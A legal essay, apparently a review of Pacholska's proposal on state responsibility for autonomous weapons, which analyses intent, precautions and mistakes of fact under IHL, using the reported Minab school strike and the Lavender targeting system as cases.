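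Gupta also discusses Pacholska only briefly, giving her proposal a couple of sentences and omitting her view of honest mistakes, on which much of her article depends. Gaeta addresses similar questions about attribution, but in reply to Boutin and to an earlier suggestion that autonomous software in cyber operations might count as a state agent. Gaeta's argument that weapons are tools applies equally well to Pacholska's proposal.

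### Whose intent counts?

Even if the weapon's conduct counts as Alpha's, a court still has to decide whether that conduct breached IHL. This may be the most serious difficulty, and none of these critics raises it.

Take the careful commander for whom Pacholska designed the proposal. The commander reasonably believed that a reviewed and tested weapon would attack only lawful targets, and the belief turned out to be false. By the reasoning she applied to Variant I, this looks like an honest and reasonable mistake, so the commander breached nothing. There would then be no breach of IHL to charge the commander with, and much of the unfairness disappears. (She may think that using such an unpredictable weapon is never reasonable. But then her exception for honest mistakes stops where reliance on these machines begins, and she doesn't explain why.)

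The link between the state's responsibility and the commander's punishment is also looser than she suggests. A state can accept responsibility and compensate the families without charging anyone, and a war crime requires a state of mind that a careful commander lacks. The families have the stronger complaint. If neither the commander nor anyone else in Alpha's government or armed forces breached any obligation, Alpha owes the families nothing under IHL. Attributing the weapon's conduct to Alpha might seem to fill this gap.

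Whether the attack breaches distinction depends on how one reads the rule. Pacholska thinks it has a mental element. If she is right, a court could examine the commander's state of mind, but it would find an honest and reasonable belief, and the families would be no better off. If it examined the weapon's instead, it might find no intent at all, and a state could then avoid breaching distinction by handing more of its attacks to machines. The court could perhaps treat the weapon's classification of the villagers as a kind of belief and ask whether it was reasonable. But Pacholska's sources on honest mistakes are all about human decision-makers, so they don't settle whether the court should compare the weapon with a careful soldier or with other weapons of the same type.

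If Gaeta is right, an attack on civilians breaches distinction regardless of what anyone believed, and the families have a claim. But they don't need Pacholska's proposal to get it, because the attack is already attributable to Alpha, whose armed forces carried it out with one of their weapons. So for distinction, the proposal is either ineffective or unnecessary, at least for a weapon that soldiers have deployed.

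Treating the weapon as Alpha's agent could do more for the duty of precaution. That duty requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a court can assess this without asking what anyone intended. Suppose Alpha's weapon had a thermal camera that would have shown children in the group, but the weapon had changed its own rules and stopped using it, through no human carelessness. If the weapon counts as Alpha's agent, its failure to use the camera could be Alpha's failure to take a feasible precaution, and the families would have a claim that they might otherwise lack.

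Sari's analysis gives this some support. He argues that when operators let a drone choose the specific target, verification is still incomplete at launch, so the drone must be able to finish it. If it cannot, the attack violates the law. But his requirement concerns the drone's capability, and launching a drone without it is already a human error by the state. Pacholska's proposal would matter when the weapon was able to verify the target but failed to do so.

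For Pacholska's proposal to work, the duties IHL places on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack would have to apply to the weapon itself. Her analysis of Variant II under existing law depends on the opposite view, that only humans bear these duties. She calls the proposal a "minor tweak" to the law of state responsibility, but it would also require changing the primary rules of IHL.

### Weapons and diplomacy since 2022

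Pacholska wrote in 2022 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. The most relevant challenge to that claim is a June 2026 *New Scientist* report, which Sari discusses. In it, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that Ukraine had run a one-off test against Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line, where an onboard AI model searched for, identified and attacked targets inside a defined zone. The drones had no data link and sent back no video.

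Sari advises readers to treat the story with caution. It rests on one person's account, and Sari finds it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting data on its performance. Even if the story is true, it doesn't refute Pacholska. The drones had no data link, so presumably nobody could have called them off, which meets one part of her definition of a fully autonomous weapon. But nothing in the account suggests that they could change their own rules, and humans had set the zone in advance, so by her definitions they were autonomous weapons but not fully autonomous ones.

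Her claim is therefore consistent with this report, but partly because her definition is so demanding. Variant II is troubling because the commander cannot predict what the weapon will do, and a weapon can be unpredictable without rewriting its own rules. Gaeta notes that some loitering munitions, drones that search an area before striking, already use machine learning, and that users cannot fully predict how such systems will perform their tasks. The legal questions in Variant II may arise well before anyone builds the weapon that Pacholska describes.

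In its *Rolling text* (2025), the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed on a broader characterisation. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The weapon does not have to learn or alter its rules. According to a United Nations transcript, on 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus its final report, which includes a set of elements for a possible future instrument.

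On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to work towards an international agreement to regulate these weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, but some with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The decision does not change the law that would apply to Alpha today.

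The drafts are compatible with Pacholska's proposal. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, welcomed draft language recognising that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Pacholska would agree, since her proposal places all responsibility on the state.

A treaty would also be a better way to adopt the idea than a new reading of article 4. Special rules that states have agreed on take precedence over ARSIWA, so a treaty could provide that a state is responsible for everything done by the autonomous weapons its forces use. That would give the proposal the legal basis that Gupta finds missing. The treaty would still have to specify when a weapon's mistake counts as a breach, or the families could face the same problem about intent.

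Pacholska expected her proposal to be uncontroversial because states would answer only for their own objects, but the talks give some reason to doubt this. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation stated for the record that the expert group's conclusions create no new legal obligations, and that the word "must" in several paragraphs reflects only duties states already have. A government this cautious about restating its existing duties may not readily accept responsibility for every malfunction of a weapon it had reviewed, tested and used with care.

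## When AI-produced intelligence names the wrong target

Faulty or incomplete intelligence can lead to attacks on civilians. Pacholska writes that it is the most frequent cause of the harm IHL exists to prevent, yet legal scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to AI in surveillance and reconnaissance. She leaves for further research whether it is a mistake of fact or a technical error when such a system gives a commander wrong information, and whether IHL distinguishes between the two at all.

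### Mistake of fact or technical error

A mistake of fact is a false belief, such as the belief that a school is a barracks. A technical error is an equipment failure, as when a missile's steering jams and it hits a house nobody aimed at. In Pacholska's view, an honest mistake of fact prevents a breach of distinction only if the attacker took all feasible precautions. She writes that harm from a technical error is traditionally not considered a breach of IHL, and she mentions no such condition for it. An army that can call a strike on the wrong target a technical error might therefore never have to explain what precautions it took.

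Pacholska is more careful in a footnote near the start of her article. She writes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as *force majeure*, which excuses conduct that would otherwise be wrongful. A design failure is different, because overlooking it could make the state responsible under the duty to review new weapons. The footnote and the later passage aren't quite consistent, since a state needs an excuse only if it has breached an obligation. The difference could matter to victims, because Article 27 of ARSIWA leaves open whether a state that relies on *force majeure* must still compensate for material loss. If there was no breach, that question doesn't arise.

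Force majeure is also a narrow excuse. Article 23 requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply. A state cannot rely on it if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. An undetectable fault that swaps two sets of coordinates after the staff have checked them might qualify, but a failure to update a database would not.

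Most wrong intelligence from AI resembles a false belief more than a weapon malfunction. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, does not cite Pacholska, but he draws a distinction that helps with her question. Software may malfunction and flag a person who lacks the features it was built to detect, or it may work as designed and flag civilians who share those features. If a program flags a farmer because he changes phones as often as a fighter does, the software is working as designed, and the commander has a false belief about the farmer. Even when the software malfunctions, the weapon goes where the commander aims it. It therefore makes sense to treat both cases as mistakes of fact and to ask about precautions in both.

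Pacholska also has a policy reason for leaning the same way. She warns against treating every malfunction of military AI as a technical error. She cites a 2021 report by United Nations experts on the war in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition's own investigators often blamed civilian losses on "technical error" without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures. A state can hardly call such an error unforeseen when it has already happened many times.

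### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

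The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The newspaper also reported the preliminary findings of an American military inquiry, which Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, summarises in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). According to these findings, the targeting coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that wrongly labelled the school as military. The internal report attributed the misidentification to human error, not technology.

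In September the UN mission went further, concluding that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and that the missiles had not strayed from a nearby target. It described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). News accounts differ on which war crime the mission named. Anzalone quotes a passage about launching an indiscriminate attack, and EconoTimes quotes one about making a civilian object the object of an attack. Either way, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

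It is easier to show that the military used AI in this campaign than that AI caused this error. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform powered by the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Gbele adds that analysts reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven to process intelligence and support targeting. That report is about the campaign and doesn't show that Claude had anything to do with the school.

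The evidence against Maven is more specific. In March, people familiar with the strike told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Bloomberg later spoke to people involved in the internal review. According to their account, as relayed by EconoTimes, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, Maven included it among its recommended targets, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. If that is right, Maven passed on a false label that was already in the records. The two accounts are compatible, because trusting a recommendation too much is a human error. Nobody has shown that a slower, manual process would have caught the mistake.

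### What could the military have checked?

Neither Gbele nor the news reports apply Pacholska's test to Minab, so what follows is an inference from it.

Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school, so the mistake may well have been honest. It is much harder to argue that the attackers took all feasible precautions, because evidence that it was a school had existed for years and was easy to find. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area appeared on Google Earth as early as 2017. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note saying that the site was a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three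 sources told CNN that, for "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's own target-development platform to re-verify outdated intelligence.

The best defence is that the first day of a war moves quickly and nobody can re-examine every target. Semafor reported that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. But the duty of precaution might require that kind of check. If each comparison took ten minutes, which is only a guess, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Some sites would take far longer. Still, the school was a fixed building, not an approaching threat, and the attackers chose when to strike it and how many other targets to strike that day.

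On the reported facts, then, the outdated data does not make the mistake reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Under Pacholska's test, there would be a breach of precaution and, as in Variant II, of distinction. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but Wolf notes that the duty to verify targets is probably also customary law.

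The UN mission's finding of recklessness also bears on the problem raised by Kunduz, that requiring intent seems to excuse careless attackers. If intent includes recklessness, the requirement does not excuse someone who knows the information may be wrong and attacks anyway. That would describe people who dismissed warnings about old data, but it might not describe those further along the chain who saw only a target list.

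Calling the strike a technical error wouldn't help the United States either. O'Connor reports that former officials said AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. Even if Maven had a flaw, an alert about outdated intelligence makes the result foreseeable, which rules out force majeure. Pacholska's other basis for responsibility, a design failure, is uncertain here. The weapons-review duty she relies on comes from a treaty the United States has not ratified, and Gbele notes a debate over whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare.

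### Lavender and errors that planners expect

Minab involved a single error about a building. A different problem arises when software recommends large numbers of people as targets and its users know roughly how often it is wrong. Wolf's example is Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. He relies on an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and warns that its factual basis is disputed.

According to that article, Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members. The signs of membership it used reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Anyone rated above a set threshold became a proposed target. A human operator then checked only that the person was male, because neither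 group had known female operatives. A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when the person reached home, where the attack then took place.

Israel responded that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets just as they would without such software. If so, Lavender produced leads, and the legal question is how well staff checked them. +972's sources said staff hardly checked them at all.

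Frequently changing phones doesn't make someone a lawful target. Wolf calls such clues proxy features, because they stand in for the facts that matter legally. Each clue may be weak evidence alone but much stronger in combination with others. In his illustration, a person who shows all ten of a system's clues has a 90% chance of being a real target, and a person who shows only nine may have an 80% chance. An army should therefore expect about 100 misidentifications among 1,000 people recommended on all ten clues, and about 200 among 1,000 recommended on nine. Wolf invented these percentages to explain the method, so they are not estimates for Lavender.

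Human review can reduce the number. If a share *p* of recommendations is correct and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, the expected number of misidentified people left in 1,000 recommendations is

1,000 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

If software recommends 1,000 people as targets and is right about 90% of them, reviewers who catch half the errors will still miss 50 misidentified people. The reported check that a target is male would probably catch far fewer than half, because software trained on male operatives would seldom flag a woman, and every man it flagged by mistake would pass.

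The phrase "error rate" can also mislead. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets whom the system flags, but in his numerical examples he uses the share of flagged people who are not targets. The two can differ greatly when fighters are rare. Suppose a population of 100,000 includes 1,000 fighters, and a system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. Its list would contain 900 fighters and 990 civilians, so about 52% of the people on it would be civilians. A commander who hears only that the system misidentifies 1% of civilians could badly underestimate that share.

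### Can an expected error be reasonable?

Neither Wolf nor +972 discusses whether these errors would be honest and reasonable mistakes in Pacholska's sense. In Wolf's 90% case, a commander could sincerely think that each person on the list is probably a fighter, while knowing that about 100 of the 1,000 are not. That belief is weaker than the one in Milanovic's definition, where the attacker honestly believes that the target is a combatant. But if honesty required certainty, hardly any attack based on intelligence would meet that standard.

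A known error rate cannot by itself make every mistake unreasonable. Human analysts make errors too, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI must make more. A rule that punished armies for knowing their error rate would also discourage them from measuring it. Wolf argues for encouraging measurement instead, as the first precaution an army can take.

Once the army knows the error rate, it has to act on it. Wolf thinks that using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the rate is extremely high and operators don't correct the errors. At lower rates, the army's obligations depend on which further precautions are feasible, and he says that states may weigh the lives a precaution would save against the military disadvantage it would cause. Halving an error rate of 20% would spare about 100 people per 1,000 recommendations, while halving a rate of 1% would spare about five. A delay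 that halves the error rate might therefore be mandatory at 20% but optional at 1%.

An army can also raise the threshold, but then it misses more real fighters. In another of Wolf's examples, a system that flags only people who show every clue is right 99% of the time but finds only half the real targets. IHL doesn't specify a number for the threshold. Whoever sets it decides, before any commander sees a name, how many civilians the army will mistake for fighters.

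The circumstances of the attack also matter. A commander under fire might reasonably act on 90% confidence that a person is not a civilian, while a planner with time to check could not. A man whom software has tracked to his home may be dangerous in general, but he doesn't pose the immediate threat that someone approaching a base in the dark might pose. If there is time, a one-in-ten chance that he is a civilian is a good reason to look again.

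An army that expects 100 errors also cannot call each one force majeure. It foresaw them and chose to run the risk.

### Does the source of an error matter?

Pacholska's question about technical errors is hard to reconcile with her view in Variant I that the source of an error is legally irrelevant. If the source is irrelevant, a state should not escape responsibility by tracing the error to a machine. The Variant I view is the better one, and it largely settles the question she leaves open. A court should ask how the attackers verified the target, whatever the error is called.

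A critic could still object that AI changes the way people make mistakes. Bo's 2025 article stresses errors that arise in the interaction between humans and AI, and for those it is artificial to ask which of the two was at fault. Gbele is concerned that AI systems can spread outdated data quickly through a targeting process, that staff may trust a machine's output more than their own judgement (automation bias), and that it may be hard to find out how the system reached its classification. She concludes that a human decision alone does not satisfy the duty to verify if opaque or poorly tested software has shaped the information that person sees.

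Minab may illustrate the first two problems together. If Maven drew on the same records that mislabelled the school, anyone who treated its recommendation as independent confirmation was counting the same mistake twice. Sentries who copy each other's reports could cause the same error, but software can repeat a false label across thousands of files, each time as if it were a new result.

Pacholska has a good reply, which is that all of these facts affect which precautions are feasible and whether a belief is reasonable, as a sensor's record of flagging civilians would in Variant I. For example, a commander who cannot find out why software flagged a building should look for a second source. So the law does not need a separate rule for machines, and "legally irrelevant" can simply mean that an error's source neither creates nor removes a breach.

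The reply works only if the inquiry covers more than the final decision. Pacholska writes that what matters is whether the commander verified the target, but the person giving the order may have no time to examine software that others selected years earlier. An official told KEYT that the failures behind Minab went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including the choice of software and the features it looks for. He cites a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor and concluded that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". On that reading, if the process leading to a strike was negligent, a state cannot defend the strike by showing that the officer who ordered it was diligent.

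Outsiders may still be unable to apply the test. They would need to know how old the data was, how often the system had been wrong before and how long each reviewer spent on a target, and the attacking state holds most of those records. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the Minab findings from the public until after the November midterm elections. Until the Pentagon publishes them, the public account of what its staff checked will come largely from anonymous sources.
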